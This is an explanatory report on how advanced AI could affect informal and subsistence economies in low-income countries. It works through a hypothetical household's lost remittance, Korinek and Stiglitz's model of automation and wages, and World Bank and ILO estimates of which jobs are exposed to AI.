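# How advanced AI could affect economies built on informal and subsistence work

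## Informal and subsistence economies, and how a foreign shock reaches them

In the poorest countries, most people earn a living without a formal employer. They grow food and eat much of it, sell goods or repairs on a small scale, or work for a relative or neighbour without a written contract. Informal work brings in pay or profit but lies outside labour law, social insurance and usually the tax system. Subsistence work produces things, nearly always food, that the household mostly consumes itself. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most tasks of a skilled remote worker at lower cost, could take over little of the work on a small maize field. It can still change the farmers' income, because part of that income depends indirectly on export orders, foreign wages and world prices.

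### How people earn a living

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, counts 90.2 per cent of workers as informal in the 25 countries the World Bank classes as low-income, against 83.4 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 53 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, as Macao News reported in *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks*. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, puts the share at 57.9 per cent for the world in 2025 and 8.1 per cent for Northern America and Europe. In the least developed countries, a UN list that largely overlaps with the low-income group, the share fell only from 93.1 per cent in 2005 to 88.6 per cent in 2025. At that pace, it would take about 170 more years to fall to half.

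Average rates of informal employment hide large differences between countries. Alayande, in *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy*, puts the informal sector at 93 per cent of employment in Nigeria, 84 per cent in Kenya and 21 per cent in South Africa. Most informal workers in Nigeria and Kenya farm, and the next largest group works in small-scale trade.

In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed and almost 90 per cent are in businesses with fewer than ten people, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The self-employed share is higher in low-income countries alone, at 80.3 per cent in older World Bank figures cited in Brink News' *Self-Employment Is Highest in Lower-Income Economies*. Poorer workers are also less likely to have a wage job. *Jobs for the next generation*, a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist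 (Gill, 2026), reports that 70 per cent of workers living on less than $3 a day have no wage job, against 24 per cent of those living on more than $8.30. About 62 per cent of the poorest group work in agriculture. People in this group work almost as much as better-off people but earn very little from it.

The meaning of a figure like 90 per cent depends on how informality is defined. Informality describes jobs rather than workers, as Our World in Data (2026) notes, so one person can hold a formal job in the morning and an informal one at night. Informal jobs also exist inside registered firms and government offices. The ILO series that Our World in Data (2025) republishes includes farmers who grow food only for their own household, whereas newer statistical standards treat such farming as work but not as employment. Informal workers are not equally poor. The OECD's *Breaking the Vicious Circles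 of Informal Employment and Low‑Paying Work* describes a lower tier, 54 per cent of informal workers on average, who earn less than half their country's median, and a smaller upper tier who do noticeably better.

That leaves a small number of formal jobs: teachers, civil servants, bank clerks, miners, and the staff of firms that sell abroad. Jobs that depend on foreign demand tend to pay better and are less often informal, especially in low- and middle-income countries, according to a summary of ILO findings in Altiorem's *World of work series*. People who lose such jobs usually have no equally good job to move to.

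### One household, three kinds of work

In an invented household in a low-income country, a couple has three children at home and a grown daughter in the capital. They grow maize and beans to eat that would cost $60 a month to buy, which is subsistence work. They also sell their surplus crops for $15 a month, and the wife clears $45 a month from an unlicensed stall selling soap and cooking oil. Both of these activities are informal work. She may weed the field at dawn and open the stall at nine, and a statistician would classify the two kinds of work separately.

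The daughter processes claims for a foreign insurance company. Her job is formal because she has a contract, pays tax and contributes to a pension. She earns $200 a month and sends $50 of it home. If she cleaned houses in the same city for cash, her work would be informal. If she worked abroad, the $50 would be a remittance, which is money that migrants send to households in their country of origin.

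Nobody in the village works for an exporter, and yet nearly half of the household's cash comes from one.

### Direct and indirect effects

AI affects this economy directly when somebody inside it uses AI. The couple might photograph a diseased leaf and get an AI diagnosis by phone, or a bank in the capital might replace its clerks with AI. An indirect effect starts with AI in another country and arrives through trade, migration or prices. The World Bank stresses that indirect effects reach even countries that use and produce little AI.

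Direct and indirect effects can be hard to tell apart. If the daughter's employer buys software that does her job, the effect is direct. If the insurer buys the same software and cancels the contract, the effect is indirect, but she loses her job either way. The distinction still matters for policy, because a government can slow or speed the use of AI at home but has almost no say over what a foreign insurer does.

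### Six channels

A transmission channel is a route by which a change abroad alters incomes in another country. Six of them matter here.

Service exports are the quickest to react. In business-process outsourcing (BPO), firms handle office work such as calls, data entry and claims processing for clients who are often abroad. The work is delivered electronically, so a client can move it as soon as a cheaper alternative does it well enough. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, points to early negative effects in call centres and outsourcing in India and the Philippines. Other studies reviewed by the World Bank find no measurable effect, or suggest that outsourcing could grow as AI makes workers more productive.

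Firms make shirts, shoes and electronics for export in low-wage countries because the work takes many people. If machines in the buyer's country can do the sewing, a firm may bring production back, which economists call reshoring. This would threaten export-led development, in which workers move out of farming and informal work into industries that sell to richer countries. For a country with few factories, the loss would be mostly jobs that are never created. That is a large worry because so many young people will need work. *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.2 billion young people who will reach working age in developing and emerging economies over the decade to 2035. Its rough extrapolation has only about 400 million of them in work by then.

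The shock reaches these economies through commodity prices. AI hardware needs minerals that developing countries mine, and a richer world would probably buy more coffee and copper, which would push prices up. AI could also push prices down by helping rival producers mine more cheaply. These price changes affect what traders offer farmers for their crops and what governments collect in royalties and export taxes.

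Remittances depend on migrants' jobs, many of them in cleaning, construction, driving and care. Job losses abroad can therefore reduce incomes even in villages that sell almost nothing to the outside world.

Capital flows are the loans and investments that cross borders. According to figures cited by the World Bank, the biggest American AI companies are expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If savings flow towards data centres because they earn more there, a poor country may pay more to borrow for a road or a power line. Borrowing could later become cheaper if people who have grown rich from AI look for places to invest.

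Import prices may fall because, as Gambacorta and colleagues note, countries can buy goods and services made with AI more cheaply. Energy may be an exception, because data centres use a lot of electricity and may push up its price. Households gain from cheaper imports only in proportion to how much they buy, so a family that eats its own maize gains little.

The terms of trade combine two of these movements by dividing the price of a country's exports by the price of its imports. If export prices fall by 10 per cent and import prices by 20 per cent, the ratio rises from 1 to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so each sack of coffee buys an eighth more from abroad. But a coffee grower who spends her money on local food and school fees has 10 per cent less to spend, even though the country's terms of trade have improved.

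### Where one lost wage goes

Now suppose the insurer stops sending claims. The daughter takes informal work selling meals for $80 a month, as most people in her position do, because few can afford to stay idle. She sends home $10. Several neighbours also had children in the claims office, so they receive less money too and buy less from the mother's stall.

| Monthly income at home | Kind of income | Before | After |
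|---|---|---|---|
| Food grown and eaten | Subsistence | $60 | $60 |
| Surplus crops sold | Informal | $15 | $15 |
| Market stall | Informal | $45 | $40 |
| Money from the daughter | Share of her earnings | $50 | $10 |
| Total | | $170 | $125 |
| Cash only | | $110 | $65 |

The household loses 26 per cent of its income but 41 per cent of its cash, and it needs cash for school, medicine and fertilizer. Food from the field keeps the family from hunger but doesn't cover school fees. If the couple skip fertilizer to save money, the field produces less food the next season.

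The loss also spreads in the city. The daughter used to have $150 a month for rent, minibus fares and cooked food, and now has $70. Her landlord and the food sellers, most of them informal workers, together lose the other $80. The state loses her income tax and pension contribution.

Cheaper imports offset a little of the loss. If the family spends a third of its remaining cash on imported goods, and those become 10 per cent cheaper, it saves about $2 a month, against a loss of $45. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of a household with few wages and few purchases, where losing one job can outweigh a broad fall in prices. A household with no relative in export work would get only the $2 saving.

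### Exposure, and three forces on employment

Most forecasts of AI and jobs start from exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or assist. The measure the World Bank uses covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It scores 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations by how feasible they seem to automate. An occupation's average score, and how widely the scores vary across its tasks, determine whether it counts as exposed and how strongly. Combining these results with the number of people in each occupation gives an exposure figure for a country.

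Exposure scores don't measure whether people use AI or lose their jobs to it. A clerk may have a highly exposed job in an office with no reliable electricity. The scores also leave out every indirect effect, so the mother at her stall scores close to zero even though she lost income.

Once a firm uses AI, the outcome depends on three forces, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe in models that treat a job as a bundle of tasks. The World Bank builds on the same framework. Displacement is the loss of work when AI takes over a task. The productivity effect creates work, because cheaper production leads customers to buy more, and the extra output needs labour for the tasks people still do. Finally, new tasks appear, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

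If AI took over 40 per cent of the working time on each claim, a claims office with 100 clerks would need only 60 to handle the same number of claims. If lower prices brought in 30 per cent more claims, it would need 78. If checking the software's decisions created ten more posts, the total would be 88. Since the office would still need fewer workers than before at the same wages, the change would be a labour-saving innovation.

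If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and there are no new tasks, the volume of work must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep all 100 clerks employed. When the share is 40 per cent, the volume must grow by two-thirds, which a thriving business might manage. At 80 per cent it must grow by 400 per cent, and at 95 per cent by 1,900 per cent. As *s* approaches 1, growth in orders can almost never be enough, and employment comes to depend on new tasks. Experience with today's partial automation is therefore an uncertain guide to advanced AI.

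Poor countries face a further problem because automation can eliminate jobs in one country and create them in another. Workers in the claims office are displaced, while the foreign insurer and its customers get the savings and may spend them at home. The insurer may also hire the people who check the software near its own headquarters. Employment could rise worldwide while falling in the country that used to do the work.

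### AI in the office, and AI with robots

How far displacement goes depends on whether AI can do physical work. In the office-only case, AI does most tasks that a skilled person could do remotely, but people still do the physical work. In the robot case, AI also runs machines that do most physical work. Office-only AI threatens the daughter's claims job but has little effect on the garment worker and the migrant builder, except to the extent that office workers who lose their jobs spend less or compete for theirs. In the robot case, factory exports and migrants' manual jobs are also at risk, and eventually so is farming.

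Most existing evidence concerns AI that affects only office work and is weaker than advanced AI would be. Gambacorta and colleagues present a ranking in which agriculture, transport and construction are the least exposed industries, because generative AI affects manual tasks less than robotics does. They also claim that informal workers face greater automation risks, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking if most informal workers farm, haul, build and sell in person. Alayande instead expects informality to shield African workers from AI-related job losses in the short term, but later to keep them from much of the gain.

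The World Bank has modelled something close to the robot case in its advanced scenario, where AI's abilities spread to manual tasks. In that scenario, 10 per cent of the occupations not yet exposed to AI become exposed each year, and three-quarters of occupations count as exposed by 2035. The rate is 2.5 per cent a year in its moderate scenario, which it thinks is the most likely. Even when a robot can do a job, it has to be cheaper than the worker, which is much harder on a farm where a day's labour costs a few dollars than in a rich country's garment factory or warehouse. People in poor countries could therefore lose their jobs to robots in rich countries well before any robots are used in their own.

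There are three competing views of the outcome. The most pessimistic is that AI destroys the value of cheap labour, the main thing poor countries have to sell, so they can no longer grow rich the way other countries did. Others, including the World Bank, argue that AI puts few jobs in poor countries at risk and supplies expertise they badly lack, such as that of doctors, agronomists and business advisers. The third view is that the gains are real, but poor countries will fall further behind because of a long adoption lag, the number of years by which one country's productive use of a technology trails another's.

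## The view that AI destroys the value of cheap labour

Many poor countries pay for imported medicine, fuel and machinery with crops, minerals and low-paid labour. If AI and the machines it controls can do that work for less, an hour of their workers' labour will buy fewer imports. This argument is mostly about robots, because the cheap labour that poor countries sell is largely manual, but its proponents also apply it to call centres and data entry.

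Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) models the worry that AI will destroy the value of cheap labour. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and later writers on the subject still build on it.

### A world of capital and labour

The poor country in the model owns no capital. Its people turn their labour into simple goods such as cloth, one unit of labour for each unit of cloth, and trade the cloth for things to consume. Firms in rich countries combine the cloth with capital. Call the world's capital *K*, which includes the skills of trained workers, and call the world's unskilled labour *L*. World output is then

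*Y* = *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

where ^ means "to the power of" and *a* lies between 0 and 1. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. It has the convenient property that capital's owners receive a share *a* of all income and unskilled workers receive the rest. If *a* is 0.3, capital gets 30 per cent and labour 70 per cent.

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here equals labour's share of income divided by the number of workers:

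*w* = (1 − *a*) × *Y*/*L* = (1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^*a*

The country's only export is labour, in the form of cloth. The wage *w* is the quantity of imported goods that a unit of this labour buys, so it is also the country's terms of trade.

Automation is a rise in *a*. If production is a long list of tasks and capital does a share *a* of them, then machines that can do more of the list raise *a*. Firms adopt the new method only if it gets more output from the same inputs, which happens when *K*/*L* is above 1. (This doesn't mean one machine per worker. The units are chosen so that the old and new methods are equally good at a ratio of 1.)

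A small rise in *a* changes the wage in two opposite ways. For each unit of the rise, the proportional change in the wage is

ln(*K*/*L*) − 1/(1 − *a*)

The logarithm is the productivity effect, the growth in output as firms rely more on capital, which is plentiful. The other term is displacement, the loss from labour's smaller share. The model's main result, Proposition 3, is that displacement is larger whenever *K*/*L* is below e^(1/(1 − *a*)), where e is about 2.718. When *a* is 0.3, that limit is about 4.2. Below the limit, automation is labour-saving, and a country whose income comes from labour becomes poorer in absolute terms, even though the world as a whole becomes richer.

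Suppose *K*/*L* is 2 and *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Output per worker rises 7 per cent, from 2^0.3 = 1.231 to 2^0.4 = 1.320. The wage falls 8 per cent, from 0.7 × 1.231 = 0.862 to 0.6 × 1.320 = 0.792. If *K*/*L* is 6 instead, the same change raises output by 20 per cent and the wage by 2.5 per cent. Labour is so scarce in this case that saving some of it raises output enough to make 60 per cent of the new output worth more than 70 per cent of the old.

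Nobody can look up *K*/*L* in these units, but statisticians could check an equivalent condition, which is whether output grows enough to offset the fall in labour's share. When that share falls from 70 to 60 per cent, output has to grow by a sixth to keep the wage where it was. The arithmetic is the same as in the claims office. If machines take over a seventh of labour's work, the volume of work must grow by a sixth. Automation is dangerous to wages when it is good enough for firms to adopt but doesn't raise output by much.

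Advanced AI with capable robots would raise *a* by much more. If *a* went from 0.3 to 0.7 with *K*/*L* still at 2, output would rise by 32 per cent and the wage would fall by 43 per cent.

Real countries own some capital, and its return goes up. In the example where *a* rises to 0.4 and *K*/*L* is 2, the return rises by 43 per cent. Proposition 4 gives the amount of capital per worker below which a country still loses:

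(*K*/*L*) × [1 − (1 − *a*) ln(*K*/*L*)] / [1 + *a* ln(*K*/*L*)]

With *a* at 0.3 and *K*/*L* at 2, this comes to 0.85, or 43 per cent of the world average. A country whose people own less capital than that, counting their skills as capital, loses from a small increase in automation. A foreign-owned factory doesn't count, because its profits go abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

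### When capital has time to grow

The analysis so far holds the amount of capital fixed. But a higher return encourages people to invest until the return falls back to the level savers require. The wage must then be higher than it was before automation, because the better technology produces more income and each unit of capital earns only what it used to, so the gain goes to workers. In the example that began with an 8 per cent loss, the wage recovers its old level once capital per worker (*K*/*L*) has grown by 24 per cent. It ends about 17 per cent above that level, when *K*/*L* has risen from 2 to about 3.6.

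Korinek and Stiglitz themselves derive this strong objection to the pessimistic view, but it is less reassuring for larger increases in *a*. If *a* rises to 0.7, capital per worker has to more than double before the wage recovers and grow about fortyfold before the adjustment is complete. Something else would probably run short before then.

Their three-factor model allows for that by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land. It receives a share *g* of income, and labour's share becomes 1 − *a* − *g*. Growing capital now makes both land and labour scarcer, so landowners can capture the gains. Suppose *g* is 0.4, *K*/*L* starts at 1.5 and *a* again rises from 0.3 to 0.4. After capital has fully adjusted, land rents are 30 per cent higher and the wage is 14 per cent lower.

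| Effect of raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.4 | World output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scarce land, *K*/*L* = 2, capital fixed | +7% | −8% | +43% |
| No scarce land, *K*/*L* = 2, capital adjusts | +36% | +17% | 0% |
| No scarce land, *K*/*L* = 6, capital fixed | +20% | +2.5% | +59% |
| Land share 0.4, *K*/*L* = 1.5, capital fixed | +4% | −31% | +39% |
| Land share 0.4, *K*/*L* = 1.5, capital adjusts | +30% | −14% | 0% |

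Proposition 5 states the condition for a lasting loss as a limit on natural resources per worker. Equivalently, *K*/*L* before the change must be below e^(*g*/(1 − *a* − *g*)). Without a scarce resource, *g* is zero and the limit is 1, and no firm would automate with *K*/*L* below 1 anyway. If *g* is 0.4, the limit is 3.8, so a lasting loss is possible over a wide range of *K*/*L*.

But a land share of 0.4 is far too high for today's world. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 per cent. With that figure, wages suffer a lasting loss only if *K*/*L* is between 1 and 1.08. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they expect the share to stay low for a long time, though it would eventually rise if robot factories and solar panels filled the world.

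Skilled labour is a more plausible bottleneck because it receives far more income than land does. Korinek and Stiglitz note that skilled workers might take all the gains and more, leaving the unskilled worse off even in the long run. If skilled labour's share is 0.30 and capital's is 0.35, the limit is about 2.4. But advanced AI can by definition do most of what a skilled remote worker does, so it should make many of those skills less scarce.

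The case for a permanent fall in wages therefore depends mainly on machines that replace workers more completely than the Cobb-Douglas form allows. Suppose a sewing robot does the work of ten garment workers who each earn $3 a day. The workers are cheaper as long as the robot costs more than $30 a day to own and run. If that cost falls to $10, nobody will pay the workers more than $1 a day each for the same work, shipping costs aside. When capital and labour are perfect substitutes, the cost of the machine sets the wage, and all the long-run gains go to whoever owns the scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz describe an extreme case in which unskilled workers can no longer produce enough to pay for the food and shelter they need.

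Trammell and Patel argue more broadly that, even if wages don't fall, poor countries will lose a source of catch-up growth once capital can replace labour. These countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades because imported machines and know-how made underused labour productive. Without this source of growth, Trammell and Patel argue, countries' relative incomes will stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

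### A loss that a country cannot tax back

Economists often respond to worries about automation by noting that the winners could compensate the losers. In the example with *K*/*L* at 2, workers lose about $5.70 and owners of capital gain about $12.90 for every $100 of original world output. A government with authority over both groups could tax the owners enough to fully compensate the workers and still leave the owners richer than before. Such a tax might do little harm to the economy, because most of the owners did nothing to earn the windfall.

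Taxing the winners to compensate the losers works only if both live in the same country. If the workers live in Bangladesh and the owners in the United States, Bangladesh can tax only the people who have lost. It can spread the loss more fairly but can't eliminate it. Compensation would have to come from the winning countries, and *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2021) describes such transfers as "voluntary and limited".

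Few countries are as badly placed as the one in the model. In a country whose people own 0.4 units of capital per worker, a fifth of the world average, capital owners gain about 45 per cent of what workers lose. To cover that share of the losses, the government would have to collect all of the gains, which is difficult where most businesses are informal and few pay tax. Falling wages also cut tax revenue just when more people need help.

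The worst case in Korinek and Stiglitz is a crowded country with little farmland that exports factory goods and imports food. Its workers live above subsistence only because foreigners buy what they make. If wages in export factories fall below the cost of food, the country has to grow the food it used to import. Better farming would help but might not be enough. Countries that pay for food by exporting oil or minerals could face the same problem if AI reduces demand for them.

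### Losing the way up

Cheap labour gave East Asian countries a chance to learn new industries as well as earn wages. Advisers once told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, its strength at the time. It instead went into textiles in the 1960s, heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. Its income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020, although inflation accounts for part of that rise. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss this history, but their model leaves out learning, so a worker in it who makes cloth for ten years is no more productive at the end.

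*AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in December 2025, describes development as a ladder on which countries learn from simple export work how to do more complex work. It argues that AI could remove the lower rungs.

Remote service jobs would be the first to disappear. Kenya hopes that outsourcing will create a million jobs in five years, and Rwanda has invested in internet infrastructure to attract foreign firms. Such work pays two to four times as much as factory work. But once AI can replace a remote worker, using it for one more task costs almost nothing. The commentary cites a forecast that outsourcing in India could lose perhaps half a million jobs in three years.

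Factories would then become harder to start. A garment or food-processing plant used to need little capital, and a worker on $3 a day could compete with an American on $150 even with poor equipment. If competitors use AI to cut cloth, manage stock and inspect electronics, low wages may no longer make up for old machines, and newcomers may not afford new ones. As their wages rose, existing producers could then keep work that would once have moved to a poorer country. AI Frontiers repeats a prediction that up to 60 per cent of Bangladesh's garment jobs could disappear within 15 years.

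The factories that did open would also train fewer people. Someone who learns quality control in an export plant may later start a business, join a competitor or teach others, so the skill spreads to firms that never sell abroad. A plant with 50 workers spreads skills this way much less than one with 1,000. The country could lose this benefit even if it kept its export revenue.

The argument about training seems the strongest because it holds whatever the new machines cost. Expensive machines keep poor countries out of the industry, while cheap ones would let them in but their factories would employ few people. However, the evidence is limited. The job losses for India and Bangladesh are forecasts, and the commentary acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing. It relies instead on a two-decade decline in the number of workers factories need, most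 of which happened before today's AI.

### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

Korinek and Stiglitz present a risk rather than a forecast. They also allow for labour-using innovation, which raises the demand for workers. Their plain-language summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, gives the example of mechanized spinning in the Industrial Revolution, which raised a spinner's output about 500-fold, required less skill and eventually helped to raise wages. They don't consider large labour-saving change unlikely this time, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of it would justify preparing.

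The wage falls in the model because automation happens at once while capital stays fixed. If *a* took ten years to rise from 0.3 to 0.4 and capital per worker grew by a little over 2 per cent a year, the wage would end where it began. Slow adoption could therefore prevent most of the loss. But a poor country can't protect its export wage by keeping AI out of its own factories, because that wage depends on how fast buyers and competitors adopt AI.

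*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) exercise that compared slow and fast adoption over five years. Both scenarios assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. The roughly 50 participants expected factory work to return to rich countries and capital to leave poorly prepared ones, especially if adoption was fast. They still expected AI to raise growth in low-income countries, but by less than in rich ones. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that poor countries would have a smaller relative share rather than an absolute loss.

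Falling wages could also slow automation, since employers have less reason to replace workers who have become cheap. Korinek and colleagues point out that this effect stops once wages reach subsistence and can't fall further. The effect is also weak in poor countries because inventors respond mostly to wages in rich ones. A machine designed to replace a worker paid $150 a day may cost little to copy and use elsewhere.

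Poor countries also import things that AI makes cheaper. The model measures the wage in imported goods, so the 8 per cent loss is already net of this gain. But the model has only one consumption good, so it can't distinguish a country that imports software from one that imports rice. It also has no local market, even though most workers in poor countries sell to their neighbours. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which includes a local market, displaced formal workers move into informal work, but a higher relative price for informal goods protects their wage.

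The savings also have to reach the buyer. The model assumes competition, while Korinek and Stiglitz expect a few firms in a few countries to dominate AI. In *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models a country whose firms replace local workers with AI agents bought from abroad. Suppose a task costs $10 when a worker does it and $1, before the supplier's profit, when an agent does it. If the supplier keeps 15 per cent of the $9 saving, it charges $2.35.

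Levy Yeyati's calculation uses Brazil's economy as the reference and assumes that wages are already as low as people will accept. Under these conditions, further use of agents in local services reduces the country's real output if the supplier's share is above about 15 per cent, however little the agents cost to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66 per cent, because they can sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency that pays for the agents. Consumption can still rise while income falls if agents become cheap enough. Levy Yeyati has no data on the shares that suppliers actually keep, so the calculation shows how much market power matters but not which outcome is likely.

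*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an IMF working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), treats robots as a separate kind of capital and doubles their productivity. It finds that rich and poor countries benefit equally under a Cobb-Douglas production function. Korinek and Stiglitz get a loss from the same function because they raise *a*, so machines take over tasks that people used to do. Better machines with *a* unchanged would raise wages.

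Alonso and colleagues find harm to poor countries when robots can easily replace workers. In one version of their model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of robots leads firms to use 3 per cent more robots per worker. The rich country's output per person eventually rises by 39 per cent. The poor country's output falls at first because its savers invest abroad, where robots bring higher returns. Output later recovers and the savers earn interest from abroad, but households without savings get none of it. In another version, with two goods and two levels of skill, the poor country makes only the good that needs more unskilled labour. The price of that good falls, and the country's output can stay permanently lower.

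That last result reverses if robots replace skilled workers, because the price of the poor country's good then rises. Office-only AI does skilled work, and since *K* includes skills, it is closer to an increase in *K* than to a rise in *a*. If *a* is 0.3, doubling *K* raises the unskilled wage by 23 per cent. Even if competition from displaced office workers offset part of that gain, AI without capable robots could make a garment worker's labour more valuable while making a claims clerk's nearly worthless.

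## The view that AI supplies scarce expertise and threatens few jobs

Most people in poor countries do manual work, and today's AI mostly does office work, so it can replace few of them. It can also give them advice that usually comes from doctors, agronomists and other experts. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* bases its optimistic case mainly on these two points, and its foreword calls AI a "lifeline" for developing economies.

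The shortages of doctors and teachers are severe. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7. Even if the number of doctors per person grew by 5 per cent a year, the region would need 36 years to reach that average. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, against 15 in high-income countries.

AI could let people with less training do some of this work. A nurse might screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist. AI could also save qualified workers time, for example by drafting a teacher's lesson plans. Easier entry to an occupation can lower its wages if demand for the work doesn't grow. Demand for medical care probably would grow where so many people go without it, if patients or governments can pay.

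The advice is also cheap. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of running a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, which are short pieces of text. Companies in a few countries have already paid to develop the models, and people elsewhere can adapt free ones to their own languages. The World Bank is especially hopeful about "small AI", meaning tools that do one narrow task or run on modest equipment. Some work offline on a phone, and others answer questions over an ordinary voice call.

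AI advice can be cheap and still be bad. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics was different from the lighting in its training images. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't help much if the clinic has no medicine. Less than 0.2 per cent of published articles on AI in health care give causal evidence of its effect on the quality or efficiency of care in poor settings.

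The World Bank accepts most of this. It is optimistic only if countries adapt the tools and improve their electricity, internet and schools. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in the 2020s, and in advanced economies from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent.

### How a job comes to count as exposed

The claim that AI threatens few jobs rests on exposure scores. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the index behind the World Bank's figures. The ILO and a Polish research institute built the index from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. They scored each task by combining a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modelling.

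The spread of an occupation's scores matters as well as their average. Suppose a data-entry clerk has five tasks that score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is only 0.06. AI can do most of every task, so the employer may not need the clerk. A shop assistant whose tasks score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.23. AI might handle the stock records, but a person still has to serve customers.

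The index sorts exposed occupations into four gradients. Those in Gradients 3 and 4 have high average exposure scores and count as at risk of automation. Those in Gradients 1 and 2 have lower averages and scores that vary more from task to task, and count as jobs that AI is more likely to help. Gmyrek and colleagues cite some evidence for this rule from a study of American online data, in which demand for labour fell as average exposure rose but increased with the spread of scores.

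A press release from the World Bank (2026) gives the results for both groups of countries. The totals in this table are simple sums.

| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Total exposure | 20.7% | 32.9% |

The report's foreword gives a starker contrast, putting the share of jobs susceptible to automation at "less than a tenth" in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones, without citing a source. The first figure fits the table's 4.5 per cent. The second is far above the table's 14.2 per cent, but close to total exposure in high-income countries, which the ILO put at 34 per cent in 2025. The foreword therefore probably compares automation risk in poor countries with total exposure in rich ones. When the same measure is used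 for both groups, rich countries have about three times the automation risk of poor ones and 1.6 times the total exposure.

All these percentages depend on the threshold researchers set for counting an occupation as exposed. This index counts about a quarter of occupations, while some other studies count every occupation above the median and so report much higher shares. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact percentages, and early hiring data are consistent with it. A World Bank study of 84 economies finds that ChatGPT's release reduced online job postings in high-income countries, with a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect elsewhere. But online postings cover little of the work in a mostly informal economy.

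### Who could become more productive

The 16.2 per cent is a poor measure of how many people would gain from scarce expertise. In poorer countries, it includes many shop assistants and drivers. AI may help a taxi driver plan a route, but that is very different from giving a village access to a doctor. Farming has almost no exposure because the index scores the tasks farmers do now, which are mostly manual. The 16.2 per cent would therefore leave out a farmer who grows more maize thanks to better advice. The World Bank acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because it leaves out new tasks.

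The estimates may also be too high because they assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues find that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work and more manual work within the same occupations. After they adjust for this, exposure falls sharply in countries such as Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka, which reduces both the threat and the possible benefit. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because, for many of the poorer countries, the researchers inferred people's tasks from whether they used a computer at work, in surveys from 2012 to 2016.

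The division between jobs at risk and jobs that could benefit may not last either. Office managers are currently on the safer side because AI can do only some of their tasks, but advanced AI could do most of them. Their low-scoring tasks would then score closer to the high-scoring ones, and the occupation would count as at risk of automation. Jobs that need a person present, such as nursing or driving, would stay on the safer side for longer.

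### A small share of jobs, but many of the good ones

In low-income countries, less than 3 per cent of employment is at risk of automation, but only about 10 per cent of workers there have formal jobs. If nearly all the jobs at risk are formal, they could make up almost 30 per cent of formal employment. Losing them would do damage out of proportion to their share of total employment. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

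Gmyrek and colleagues worry most that AI may prevent poorer countries from ever creating many office jobs, which they call a "white-collar bypass". Clerical work helped bring women into paid employment in today's rich countries and gave young people a first step into a career. If AI does this work first, fewer women and young people in poorer countries will have that route into employment.

Unequal internet access makes matters worse, because the workers most at risk of displacement tend to be online already, while those whom AI could help are often offline. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 per cent have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 per cent of those workers have internet access. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3 per cent of shop assistants have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI in some way, but only a tenth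 of the people in them are online, so just 1.2 per cent of workers could use AI in an exposed job.

The problem looks smaller globally. In the 49 countries the study could cover, 441.8 million jobs could benefit from AI, and 66.9 million of those, or 15 per cent, are held by people without internet access. This is probably an underestimate, because good data are missing for many low-income countries. The study also measures whether people have internet access in general, often at home, rather than at work. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* looks at digital access at work and finds a much larger obstacle, with digital gaps holding back up to half of the jobs that could become more productive, about 17 million.

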